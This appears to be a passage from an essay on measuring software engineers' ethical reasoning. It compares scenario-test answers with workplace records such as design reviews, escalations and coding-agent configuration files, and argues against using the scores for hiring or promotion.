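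AI agents give people something else to blame. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes a vignette experiment on whether phrases like "the agent decided" make people hold the companies that sell and use agents less responsible. It also raises the question of whether developers who rely on coding agents for a long time become less likely to notice ethical issues. Answering that second question requires testing developers repeatedly, with and without the agent, because an engineer might notice a problem in a scenario she reads slowly but miss it among sixty changes awaiting her approval.

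### Records to compare with the answers

Companies already keep records that could show whether scenario answers predict anything. Each can mislead in its own way.

| Record | What a researcher could look for | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews | Whether the engineer asked who might be harmed and followed up | Some projects raise many more ethical questions than others |
| Risk reports | Whether the report named specific harms before the decision | Teams may write reports afterwards to satisfy clients |
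| Escalations to senior staff | Whether the engineer passed on a serious problem that she couldn't solve | Few escalations may mean few problems, or fear |
| Instructions to coding agents | Whether they include limits on privacy, safety or unfair treatment | The engineer may have copied them from a template |
| Formal complaints | Whether a professional body investigated | Complaints are rare, and many developers have no such body |

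*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) studies the ethical expectations that developers write into the configuration files they use to instruct coding agents. These instructions are a new kind of evidence because, unlike survey answers, they are part of the work. An engineer who says in response to a scenario that patients' photographs need protection might also have told her agent never to copy them into test data. But the file shows only what she asked for. Someone would still have to check what the agent did and whether she noticed when it didn't follow the instruction.

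Formal complaints are the most serious evidence but the least practical. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) surveys disciplinary complaints to the body that regulates engineers in Quebec. If one engineer in 1,000 faced a complaint each year, a researcher who followed 500 engineers for four years would expect two complaints, far too few to compare with test scores.

Design reviews are probably the best place to start because they happen often and leave a written record. The comparison has to be fair to people with different jobs, since an engineer who works on a cancer test has more to object to than one who works on button sizes. Researchers could list the problems that later came to light in the designs each person reviewed, then calculate the share that person had raised at the time. Raters who don't know the scenario scores should judge what counts as raising a problem.

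Such a study needs more people than one team can provide. If reasoning and conduct have a true correlation of 0.5, and the reliability is 0.7 for the test and 0.5 for the review record, measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.30. A researcher would need about 85 engineers for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The scenario test should come before the reviews, because an engineer who has just argued over a release will answer a scenario about releases differently.

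### Scores in hiring and promotion

Individual scores contain errors, and using them to decide whom to hire or promote would also change the answers. In the 2018 experiment, 42 professionals said they would build software to cheat a test. They could say so because no employer would see their names. If a promotion had depended on the answer, most of them would presumably have chosen the other option, and the company would have learned only that its staff knew which answer it wanted.

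Candidates would soon find out which answers score well. They could practise with a chatbot, learn to mention every affected group and give the approved principle for each. People with time and money to prepare would gain most. If the company tested its staff every year, the average score would rise, and managers might take this as proof that the ethics programme worked.

Using the work records in the same way would do more damage, because senior staff also use them to learn which products are dangerous. That would become harder if escalations affected promotion. Engineers would escalate trivial problems if escalations counted in their favour, and keep serious ones to themselves if escalations counted against them.

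The three frameworks could be misused in a subtler way. Roberts and Zarrin suggest that knowing which framework a team's members favour could help a company fill gaps, including by changing who is on the team. But labels from one half-hour interview are a poor basis for moving anyone. It is sensible to make sure that someone asks about law, someone about safeguards and someone about right and wrong, and a manager can do that without labelling people. She can put the three questions on the agenda of every release meeting and ask different people to answer them each time.
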